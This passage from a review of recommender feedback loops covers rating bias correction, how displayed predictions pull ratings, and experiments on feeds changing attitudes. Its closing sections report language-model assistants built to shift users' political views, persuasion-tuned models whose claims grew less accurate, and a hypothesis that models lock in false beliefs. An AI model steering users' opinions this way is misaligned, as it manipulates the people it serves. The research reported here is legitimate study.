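The LaunchCast study let later researchers check such corrections on real people by training a model on the songs that listeners chose to rate and testing it on the ten random ones. Schnabel and colleagues found that weighting during training cut the mean squared error on the random songs from 1.891 to 0.989. They estimated the propensities partly from a small share of the random ratings, so the correction needed some random exposure. They also ran a mock web shop in which 290 people looked for a coat, then rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 random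 ones. Weighting reduced the error less in that study, from 1.202 to 1.093, with propensities estimated from facts about the shoppers and the coats.

Random exposure can also show how much testing models on a deployed system's log overstates their performance. In *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*, Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) used records of news articles that Yahoo had shown at random on its front page. They kept only the records in which a chosen model would have shown the same article. These records formed the log that the model would have collected if Yahoo had deployed it.

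They then compared two ranking methods, BPR and WARP, on a score from 0 to 1. WARP scored higher on the random data (0.240 to 0.222), but BPR scored higher on the log that BPR would have collected (0.852 to 0.839). The margins of error overlap, so the reversal is only suggestive. The rise in both scores is far too large to be noise and probably reflects the narrower range of articles in the selected log, which makes them easier to rank. The inflation shrank when the deployed model sometimes showed articles it rated lower. With WARP deployed, for instance, both methods' scores fell from about 0.80 to 0.58.

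### Adjusting for the system's own predictions

When a system retrains every month, its propensities change monthly too, because each new model recommends different things. *Breaking Feedback Loops* handles this by tracing the effect of past ratings, which influence the next recommendations only through the model's current estimate of each user's preferences. The system computes the probability of each recommendation from that estimate, so engineers can record the probability and divide by it without working out why the user received the recommendation.

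The method also covers services that never recommend the same film to the same person twice. After the first showing, the film's probability of being recommended drops to zero, so ordinary propensity weighting fails. The method instead uses the person's reaction from when the film could still be recommended. On a simulated benchmark, this adjustment reduced the mean squared error from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. In the paper's other simulations, a model trained on randomly chosen items usually did even better.

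### When the person has changed

Weighting changes how much each recorded reaction counts, and random exposure changes which reactions engineers collect, but neither changes the reactions themselves. Once the service has moved Maya's score for westerns from 2 stars to 2.6, she honestly rates every western 2.6, including one shown at random. Any weighted average of those ratings is also 2.6.

The adjustment in *Breaking Feedback Loops* assumes that recommendations do not change a person's true preferences. In its causal diagram, arrows run from those preferences to all of her ratings, and no arrow runs from recommendations back to her preferences. The method for films that can appear only once also assumes that a person would react to the same recommendation in the same way at any time. If half of Maya's ratings date from before her preferences changed and half from after, pooling them gives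 2.3 stars, which was not her score in either period.

According to the paper, engineers could let preferences vary with time. Such a model could track Maya's change from 2 stars to 2.6, but not show whether the service had caused it. The LaunchCast test has the same limit. The random songs showed what listeners liked in 2006, after they had used a personalized station, but not what they would have liked without it.

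### Clicks meant to steer the system

The corrections also assume that a reaction expresses what the person thinks of the item, but some people click to train the algorithm. They may skip a song they enjoy for fear of getting too many like it, or give a thumbs-up to a song they dislike because they want more from the same genre.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built, and analyzed the behavior of 657 people. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and told the rest nothing about how it worked. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second 6.4. Differences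 in taste are very unlikely to explain this gap, because the researchers assigned both the groups and the songs at random.

Participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted don't fully explain their behavior. People told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing, although their instructions never mentioned either button. The researchers also told a random half of all participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

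One participant in the study hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. How common such steering is outside the laboratory remains uncertain. About 47 percent of participants described doing it on their own accounts, but ChatGPT produced that figure by sorting their written answers, and the result varied widely over ten attempts.

Neither random exposure nor propensity weighting solves this problem. Every song in the experiment was random, yet the clicks still depended on what people believed about the algorithm. Propensity weighting would treat the thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song as sincere and, if the song rarely appeared, give it extra weight. Comparisons between live systems can go wrong in the same way. Cen and colleagues point out that likes may rise under a new algorithm because users enjoy its suggestions less and are trying harder to change them.

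## How displayed predictions pull people's ratings toward them

Preference pollution is the pull of a displayed prediction on a person's rating. Experimenters can demonstrate it more directly than any other part of the circle, because they can change the displayed number at random and see whether the ratings move in the same direction.

### Rating old films again

*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) reports an early test in which users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, re-rated films. They mostly repeated their earlier ratings when the page showed no prediction, but when it showed a "prediction" one point above or below the earlier rating, their new ratings tended to move toward it. This happened with both accurate and inaccurate predictions, although users could also tell when a system was manipulating its predictions.

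Each person's new rating is compared with their own earlier one, so differences in taste between people can't explain the result. But these users were rating films from memory, and someone who only half remembers a film might reasonably treat the site's predicted rating as a reminder of how much she liked it.

### Ratings given straight after viewing

Adomavicius and colleagues removed the gap in memory. They described three laboratory experiments in a paper for Felfernig, Chen and Mandl's *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems*, and published them in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

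In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and immediately rated it from one to five stars. Most also saw a rating of 1.5 or 4.5 that the researchers had fixed in advance but presented as a recommender's prediction. People who saw the high figure before the episode gave it 3.48 stars on average, and those who saw the low figure before it gave it 2.78. A control group that saw no figure averaged 3.22.

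The second experiment used a working recommender. Each of 197 new participants rated familiar programs, then watched one the system had picked from programs they had never seen. Some saw the system's real prediction, others saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and a control group saw no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 stars above the real prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group. Displaying the real prediction barely changed the average, which was 0.13 stars above the prediction, compared with 0.14 in the control group.

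The third experiment replaced programs with jokes so that each person could give many ratings. After rating 50 jokes to train the recommender, 61 people rated 40 more with its predictions displayed. Ten of these predictions were genuine, and the researchers had shifted the other thirty up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. On average, ratings moved by 0.35 stars for each star that a prediction was shifted, and the pull did not level off within that range.

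In every row below, the high and low figures were three stars apart.

| Experiment | Gap between average ratings | Gap per displayed star |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy episode, invented figure shown before viewing | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Same episode, figure shown after viewing | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Same episode, figure shown before viewing and described as tentative | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Various programs, real predictions raised or lowered | 0.52 | 0.17 |
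| Jokes, real predictions raised or lowered | 1.06 | 0.35 |

The often-quoted 0.35 is therefore the figure for jokes, and the pull on television ratings was roughly half to two-thirds as strong. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the shift and the rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across participants, so at least one tended to move away from the displayed number. The researchers made their largest shifts only to predictions near the middle of the scale, where the shifted figure would still fit on the scale, so the results provide little evidence about films that a person is likely to love or hate.

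The effect on measured accuracy may be smaller than 0.35 suggests. If people averaged their own score with the displayed one, their ratings should cluster more tightly around a genuine prediction when they can see it. For jokes, the standard deviation of the difference between rating and prediction was 0.97 stars with the prediction displayed and 1.07 without it, a drop of 9 percent rather than 35. For television, it did not drop (0.96 with the prediction displayed and 0.94 without it). Some of this scatter is probably noise that displaying a prediction would not remove, and the television groups had only about 50 people each.

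### When money is at stake

People in a laboratory have little reason to rate carefully, so the pull might disappear when their answers can cost them money. The same team tested this in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018). Participants said how much they would pay, from 0 to 99 cents, for each song in a series of digital songs. In the first experiment, the displayed star ratings were random, but participants believed the system had calculated them from their tastes. In the second, the researchers shifted real predictions. The third did the same but had participants listen to a sample of each song just before naming a price. The three experiments involved 169 college students in total, according to the team's article *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* (2018).

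One extra displayed star raised the price people offered for a song by about 3.5 cents in the first experiment, 2.2 in the second and 2.0 in the third. Adomavicius and colleagues later summarized the increase as almost 20 percent, but the estimates in the study's appendix work out at roughly 18, 13 and 10 percent, so the summary fits only the first experiment. A news item from the University of Minnesota's Carlson School gave 10 to 15 percent. In the second and third experiments, people also offered about 8.5 cents more when the system's genuine prediction was a star higher. An invented star therefore raised offers about a quarter as much as a genuine one, even among people who had just heard the song.

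However, displayed ratings do not always change what people buy. In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) gave 1,107 people, nearly all of them university students, €1.98 each to spend on up to two of ten songs from the 1968 American charts. Almost no one knew the songs. Some participants saw star ratings based on an earlier group's purchases, some saw that group's download counts, and some got a recommendation after their first purchase. None of these had any real effect on how purchases were divided among the songs, though people did listen to more music. A song's sales did depend on its position on the screen and on whether the songs appeared in a grid or a scrolling list.

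The two sets of results may be compatible. A displayed rating could raise the price someone names for a single song without changing which of ten songs she likes best after hearing them all. The ratings also meant different things, since Antenore and colleagues showed what other people had bought, whereas the American students saw what they believed were predictions of their own taste. No experiment here directly tested whether unhurried comparison explains the difference, but if it does, purchases made that way are better evidence of preference than ratings of one item at a time.

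### Why the number has this effect

The MovieLens result fits a well-known account of *anchoring*, people's tendency to keep a judgment close to a number they have just seen. Suppose Maya vaguely remembers a film as worth between 3 and 4 stars. If the page shows 5, she works downward and stops at the first rating that seems plausible, which is 4. If it shows 2, she works upward and stops at 3.

Uncertain memory is a much less convincing explanation when Maya finished reading the joke a few seconds ago. As Adomavicius and colleagues argue, something else must be adding to its effect or replacing it. Some uncertainty remains even then, because Maya may know exactly how funny the joke was and still be unsure whether that amounts to three stars or four.

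A high prediction might raise ratings by putting people in the mood to enjoy what follows, an effect psychologists call priming. If so, a prediction shown only after the episode should have less pull. In the first television experiment, the rating gap was 0.70 stars when the prediction came before viewing and 0.55 when it came after, a difference easily explained by chance. Most of the pull therefore seems to arise while people are deciding on a rating. The timing test can't rule out that they recall the episode selectively at that point, for instance by dwelling on scenes that match the prediction.

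Perhaps any number shown to people would pull their ratings toward it, even if it weren't a prediction. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and found that the number it landed on affected their estimates of how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. To test whether recommendations work the same way, Adomavicius and colleagues told some television viewers that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative. The gap in ratings fell from 0.70 stars to 0.25, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They concluded that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems and so is not purely numerical. But each group had only about 30 people, and the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

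A later experiment with joke ratings adds a little evidence that trust matters. A personal prediction and the average rating from other users shifted people's ratings by about the same amount when shown separately. Shown together, they shifted ratings no more than either did alone, and people seemed to give more weight to the personal prediction. If people do treat a prediction as information about their own taste, then the more they trust a recommender, the more its predictions will distort the ratings it uses as evidence.

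The last proposed mechanism is *scale compatibility*, the idea that a displayed 4 pulls harder when the answer is also a number from 1 to 5. It can't be the only cause, because the effect still appeared in the song experiments, where participants saw stars and answered in cents. But it does seem to contribute, and the clearest evidence comes from attempts to reduce the effect by changing the display.

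### Changing the display

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, compared seven ways of displaying a predicted rating for a joke. They raised some real predictions by one star and lowered others by one star, so the high and low displays differed by two stars. For jokes with no prediction on display, the system's predictions were only 0.005 stars off on average, so a bias in the recommender itself can't explain the gaps. The study's appendix gives these results:

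| Display | Gap between ratings after high and low predictions |
|---|---|
| Exact number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Exact graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary, with two possible values | 0.45 |

None of the designs removed the effect, and even the smallest gap was far too large to be due to chance. Once the analysis accounted for differences between participants, only the binary display and the vague graphic produced a significantly smaller effect than the exact number. Making a prediction vaguer did not in itself detectably change the size of the effect.

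The graphic displays may have pulled ratings less because participants answered with numbers. In a second experiment, the team combined numeric and graphic displays with numeric and graphic ways of answering. The gap was 0.79 stars when both were numeric and 0.70 when both were graphic. It fell to 0.49 when people saw a graphic and answered with a number, and to 0.55 when they saw a number and answered with a graphic. A service could therefore reduce the pull by asking for ratings in a different form from its predictions. Netflix already shows a percentage match and collects thumbs up or down, and Adomavicius and colleagues suggest it as a setting for further tests.

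Leaving out the score worked even better. In experiments with ranked lists, the researchers told some people that the items were top recommendations and gave others the same kind of list without that label. When the lists included predicted ratings, people's own ratings moved toward them as usual. When the lists left them out, the researchers detected no effect on later ratings, whether the lists were personalized or based on other users' average ratings. This comparison is less direct than the earlier ones because the researchers couldn't believably present a list of a service's worst recommendations for contrast. A list without scores also controls which films Maya watches and rates, so selective exposure remains.

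### Correcting ratings afterward

Hiding the score doesn't correct the ratings a service has already collected. If the service recorded what it displayed, engineers could try to estimate the unaided scores, but they would need to know the strength of the pull. With a pull of 0.2 per star, which is closer to the television results, Maya's report of 3.7 after a displayed 5 would imply an unaided score of about 3.4, not 3. The strength varies with the person, the display and perhaps the system's reputation, so no single correction will work for every rating.

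Adomavicius and colleagues describe a more elaborate method, which Zhang and coauthors proposed in 2017. It assumes that people conform to an item's earlier ratings when those are close to its real quality, and react against them when they are far off. The method improved predictions of ratings somewhat. But if the people who gave those ratings had also seen earlier ones, the improvement doesn't show that the corrected scores match the ratings they would have given otherwise. No experiment had confirmed that people react against ratings that are far off. The joke experiment found no sign of this for shifts of up to 1.5 stars, though larger shifts might produce it.

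### Whether the rating or the liking moves

It matters whether a displayed prediction changes how much people like something or only what they say about it, because retraining can correct for distorted reports but not for a changed preference.

Most of the evidence suggests that displayed predictions change the ratings people report rather than their underlying preferences. Predictions shown after an episode pulled ratings about as strongly as those shown before it, even though they couldn't have changed how the episode felt to watch. The song prices suggest a deeper change, since people were willing to pay more for songs shown with higher ratings. *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, states that recommendations shape preferences as well as reflecting them. But a price that someone names while looking at a star rating is still given under that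 rating's influence, and the person might regret it the next day.

People may also have no settled preference for the displayed prediction to distort. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and in that case the prediction is one of the things they base it on. The unaided rating is still a useful comparison because it shows what the same person would have said without the system, but it doesn't necessarily measure a fixed preference.

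Asking Maya to rate the film again a week later, with the prediction hidden, would help separate these possibilities. If her rating returned to 3 stars, the prediction had probably changed only her first answer. If it stayed at 3.7, either her liking had changed or she was remembering and repeating her earlier rating. Checking whether she chose similar films on her own would help distinguish those two explanations. Adomavicius and colleagues noted in 2022 that little research had followed the effect beyond the immediate rating, even for a day, and that how it develops over repeated recommendations also needed study.

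## Evidence that feeds and assistants change what people want

Displaying a prediction can change a person's rating within seconds. Showing that a system has changed what someone wants is harder, because it requires a longer experiment and a measure that doesn't come from the system. "Want" covers several things that researchers measure separately. An *attitude* is a judgment of an issue, a person or a group, such as Maya's view of the minimum wage. A *habit* is something she keeps doing without deciding each time, such as opening an app at breakfast or leaving the list of accounts she follows unchanged. A *taste* is her liking for a kind of thing, such as westerns. A *value* is a broad and lasting commitment, for instance to fairness or security.

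*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that values are fairly persistent, while immediate wants shift with hunger, stress and circumstance. Merely choosing something can make a person like it more, most often when her initial preference was weak or uncertain. Recommenders often work in those conditions, since they suggest films and songs the user has never heard of.

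### Three psychological routes

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned three effects from psychology into simple equations for how a recommender could change a person's tastes. In each equation, a list of numbers $p_t$ describes the person's tastes at time $t$, a similar list $v_t$ describes the item she sees, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of change.

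*Mere exposure* is the tendency to like things more after meeting them repeatedly. In one experiment, people saw pictures of invented products in various proportions. Each extra showing raised their rating of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In the model, tastes move a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever the person sees, whether or not she enjoys it:

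$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \gamma(v_t - p_t)$$

Maya's liking for westerns followed the same rule earlier, with the prediction in place of $v_t$.

*Reinforcement*, which psychologists study as operant conditioning, depends on whether an item was better or worse than expected. If a film beats the standard set by Maya's past ratings, her tastes move toward it. If it disappoints her, they move toward its opposite, and a larger surprise in either direction moves them further. In simulations, a recommender that always picked the top-scoring item caused large swings in the user's tastes. The user grew keener until her expectations caught up, then a slight disappointment set off a decline that ended in boredom. Curmei and colleagues know of no such pattern in the psychological literature and suggest their equation may need revision. The evidence behind it is also less direct, since the consumer experiments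 they cite changed things like shipping costs and recorded which shop people chose.

*Hedonic adaptation* is the return of enjoyment to a usual level, written $\bar{p}$:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \gamma(\bar{p} - p_t)$$

This equation does not include the item on the screen. In one study, people's reported happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth and sixtieth seconds. In another, happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings.

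These routes can operate together, and how long a change lasts depends on the mixture. Suppose that repeated recommendations of westerns move Maya's score a tenth of the way toward 5 stars in each round, while adaptation moves it a twentieth of the way back toward her usual 2. Her score settles at 4 stars. If the service then stops recommending westerns, she loses half of the gain in about 14 rounds. Without adaptation, her score would have kept rising toward 5 until the recommendations stopped, then stayed where it was. Ratings collected while the service is still recommending westerns could look much the same in either case.

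The simulations also show that standard measures such as engagement and variety can favor a system that shifts users' tastes. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that suggested only items in the direction the user's estimated tastes had just moved. It performed worse than an ordinary recommender for users with fixed tastes, but it produced higher ratings and more variety for users subject to mere exposure, because it kept their tastes moving.

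Curmei and colleagues did not fit any of these equations to data from a real platform. The laboratory effects are real, but most come from minutes of contact with stickers, paintings or unfamiliar shapes, and it isn't obvious that watching films for a year has the same effects.

### Preference amplification at Facebook

The company that is now Meta had studied one version of this loop. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), a model gives each item a score $s$ and predicts that the user will like it with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The user's real probability of liking it is a little more extreme:

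$$P(\text{like}) = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\,r(s), \qquad r(s) = 2.33\, s\, e^{-s^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the user's sensitivity to influence, and $\alpha$ is the room left before the probability reaches 0 or 1. For positive scores $\alpha$ is $1 - \sigma(s)$, and for negative scores it is $\sigma(s)$.

For a user with $\gamma$ at 0.5 and a video with a score of 0.5, the model predicts a 62 percent chance that she will like it, but the real chance is 79 percent. After her reaction, the model raises the score, and in this setup the higher score makes her like such videos even more. At a score of 2, the prediction is 88.1 percent and the real chance is 88.6 percent, so the gap is small, but it never reaches zero. The reverse happens with videos that have negative scores. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, the model's expected estimate of the user's tastes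 grows stronger with every update unless it is exactly zero.

The theorem assumes that users drift in this way and shows what follows, so it is not evidence that they do. Curmei and colleagues object that in this model, the system's estimate directly determines the user's true preferences, which may not be how recommendations affect people.

Facebook also ran a large live test on a video recommender, in which reducing exposure to potentially objectionable videos raised engagement by up to 2 percent. This result shows a change in behavior, but not necessarily in what people wanted. People might have engaged more because reduced exposure halted a growing taste for such videos, or because they had never liked them.

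### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Field experiments give better evidence because researchers can assign people to feeds at random and survey them about their views outside the feed. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several experiments that mainly measured political attitudes.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranking to a feed that showed the newest posts first. They spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes after three months, even though the feeds were very different.

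Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranking but demoted every post from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, with 23,377 participants. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7 percent of what the control group saw and 36.2 percent of what the treated group saw. The change had no detectable effect on any of the eight planned measures, which included ideological extremity, belief in false claims and *affective polarization* (hostility toward the other party). Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

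When treated users saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than the control group to comment on it or share it (by 0.13 standard deviations). They saw more opposing posts but were slightly less likely to engage with each one. The surveys suggest that their views had not changed and that they were seeking out like-minded posts in a feed that offered fewer of them. An analyst who had only the engagement log might conclude instead that the new feed had made them more partisan.

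The near-zero estimates don't rule out an effect that matters. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or a little under 0.03 a year, so an effect too small to detect over one autumn could still matter over a decade. Nyhan and colleagues add that posts about politics made up only about 7 percent of what the median user saw, and that reducing like-minded content may not reverse the effects of increasing it. They also couldn't measure how years of Facebook use had already affected participants.

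### Half an hour of slanted recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested a brief increase in slanted recommendations. They built a copy of the YouTube interface with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, viewers chose the next from four suggestions. A "balanced" system offered two videos from each side, and a "slanted" one offered three from the side of the last video and one from the other. The four experiments involved 8,883 people, who watched for 23 minutes on average.

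The slanted system changed what people watched. The share of chosen videos that were liberal rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. People picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points because they were offered different videos. Answers to policy questions hardly changed. In one experiment, on a scale from 0 to 1, the slanted system made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Nearly all the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero.

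The surveys could detect a change. Moderates randomly assigned a liberal or a conservative first video differed afterward by two or three times the smallest effect of the recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect. In a fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at one level. *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary by CSSLab, the University of Pennsylvania laboratory that hosted the work, reports that the escalating sequences did not make viewers more extreme.

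The gap between choices and attitudes is the most useful result for anyone inferring preferences from behavior. A log from the slanted system would make both liberals and conservatives look more partisan than a log from the balanced one, although their opinions barely differed between the two systems. This controlled experiment with thousands of people shows the same menu effect as the hypothetical page of nine comedies and one drama. Liu and colleagues stress that their design does not measure the effects of months of exposure.

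### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The experiments at Meta took an algorithm away from people who were already using it, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both removing an algorithm and adding one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the default algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. About 24 percent of participants were using the chronological feed when they joined the study. The researchers randomly assigned all participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

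Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved a combined index of their political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. The algorithm's content was a plausible cause. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6 percent of the chronological one, and posts from news organizations made up 11.3 percent, compared with 26.7 percent.

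Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

The accounts that participants followed may explain this result. Gauthier and colleagues collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants after the experiment. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those moved to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. Among people who started on the algorithm, the figure was about 10 percent whether or not they left it. A follow is closer to a habit than to an opinion, and it continues to supply posts after the algorithm is turned off. In a smaller group who had installed a browser extension, people newly moved to the algorithm would have seen about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts if they had gone back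 to the chronological feed.

This is good evidence that the algorithm alters follow lists, and weaker evidence that the resulting change in attitudes lasts. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing two groups, one of which had already chosen the chronological feed, rather than by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The chronological group was older and better educated. Reweighting the data to match the groups did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may still have differed in unmeasured ways, such as their desire for control. Many of the chronological users had presumably also been exposed to the algorithm before the experiment, when they used the default feed.

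Even so, a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, although no ranking model orders it. It contains posts from the accounts that a person follows, and the ranking model helped to select those accounts, so people moved to such a feed make a poor holdout group.

### Moving hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's affective polarization in a single week. They used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent seven days moving flagged posts down in some people's feeds and adding them to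 others'.

In a survey after the week ended, people rated how warmly they felt toward the other party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the average by 2.1 degrees relative to the control group, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. The researchers estimate that each shift equals about three years of the recent national trend. The confidence intervals are wide and nearly reach zero, although questions inserted in the feed gave similar results. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but no such effect remained in the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues did not report whether the changes in warmth lasted beyond that survey.

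Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. On the YouTube copy, by contrast, people's choices changed but their attitudes mostly did not. A company that checked its model against engagement in Piccardi's experiment would have missed the change in how users felt about the opposing party.

A larger trial supports the same conclusion. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared the default ranking with five alternatives, four of them designed to reduce polarization, among 9,386 users in 2024. It reports statistically significant effects on polarization, positive experiences and active time.

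### Why the results differ

| Change to the feed | Length | Attitudes | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram ranking switched off | 3 months | No detectable effect | Less time on the platforms |
| About a third less like-minded content (Nyhan and colleagues) | 3 months | No detectable effect | More reactions per like-minded post seen |
| Slanted video suggestions (Liu and colleagues) | 23 minutes | 0.03 to 0.05 on a 0–1 scale in two groups, otherwise about zero | Choices moved 6 to 12 points |
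| X's algorithm switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | No detectable change in accounts followed |
| X's algorithm switched on (same study) | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | More conservative accounts followed |
| Hostile posts moved down or up (Piccardi and colleagues) | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder, out of 100 | No detectable effect |

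Duration cannot be the main explanation for the attitude results, since one week produced an effect and three months did not. Prior exposure fits better, because all three experiments that removed something from people used to an algorithm found no change in attitudes, while two that added something found a change. Piccardi's reduction is an exception, since it changed attitudes among people who already had X's algorithmic feed. Nyhan and colleagues also found no difference in effects between newer and longer-term Facebook users, although even their newest users had some history with the site.

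The content a study changes and the question it asks probably matter as much. Piccardi and colleagues removed posts that expressed hostility and then asked about hostility. The Meta experiments changed the order or source of everything in the feed, including family photographs. Gauthier and colleagues found shifts in views on current events, where opinions may still be forming, but none in party loyalty, which many people have held for years.

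Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on groups. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a whole online debate and finds that a chronological feed consistently makes the debate less segregated. Gauthier and colleagues found no matching change in individual users, but both findings can be right, because a feed may change who talks to whom without changing anyone's feelings. The 2026 result comes from a model, so it shows a possible effect rather than an observed one.

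A service's effects on people's habits seem to grow with time. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects experience from technology companies, whose experiments sometimes run for a year or more. When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and the effect was still growing after four months. When the music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. In both cases people had time to learn what the service was like and adjust how often they came back, which they could do without any change in which songs or videos they like.

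There is little evidence on whether algorithms change taste itself, even though critics often say they do. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes trials that nudge people toward genres they do not usually choose, and it reports a residual change in users' profiles after one combination of nudging and personalization. However, a profile is the system's summary of what someone has consumed, and the nudges influenced what people consumed. Using profiles to show that tastes changed therefore means relying on behavior that the system shaped.

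### Writing assistants

A feed influences people by selecting other people's posts to show them, whereas an assistant writes the words itself and can put them directly into the user's own text.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. Others received suggestions from an assistant that the researchers had built on GPT-3, an early language model, and set up to favor one side. Independent judges found that posts written with the assistant leaned toward its side, and the writers' answers to an attitude survey afterward leaned the same way.

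The posts alone would be ambiguous, because people might accept a convenient sentence that they don't quite believe. The survey suggests that some of them came to believe what they had written. But they took the survey right after writing, so the study cannot show whether the change outlasted the session. Part of the effect may also come from the act of writing, since people who have just argued for a position sometimes infer from their own words that they hold it.

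A company that infers users' opinions from their writing has a problem in either case. If Maya accepts a suggested sentence praising social media, the company logs it as her writing, and a model retrained on that log is more likely to suggest similar sentences.

### Persuasion in conversation

Larger trials have since measured how much models change people's opinions when they try to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved participants' agreement with a political statement by about 16 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained.

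Training a model specifically for persuasion increased its persuasive effect by as much as 51 percent, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The most effective approach was to supply many factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. A system can therefore change a person's attitudes without a detailed model of her values, which makes it harder to treat a shift toward the system's view as a sign that it understood her.

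Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether dialogues with a model change voters' attitudes toward candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about 10 points. The smaller American figures fit the idea that familiar, settled attitudes are the hardest to change.

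Several of these effects are much larger than the 2 degrees that a week of reordered posts produced, but the trial conditions favored the assistants. Participants had agreed to a focused conversation on one topic, and the researchers had told the models to persuade. The trials do not measure how much ordinary requests for recipes, advice or computer code change people who never meant to discuss their opinions, or whether training on user approval would lead a model to persuade without being told to. They also measured attitudes rather than values, and a person who changes her mind about a tax after hearing new facts may be applying the same values as before.

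### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat those beliefs to users, and then learn from what the users write next. In this repeated loop, each side treats the other's view as fresh evidence, although that view partly reflects its own. In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people and an AI system can become confident in a false belief if they trust each other enough. Simulations with language models playing the people also show a loss of variety in beliefs.

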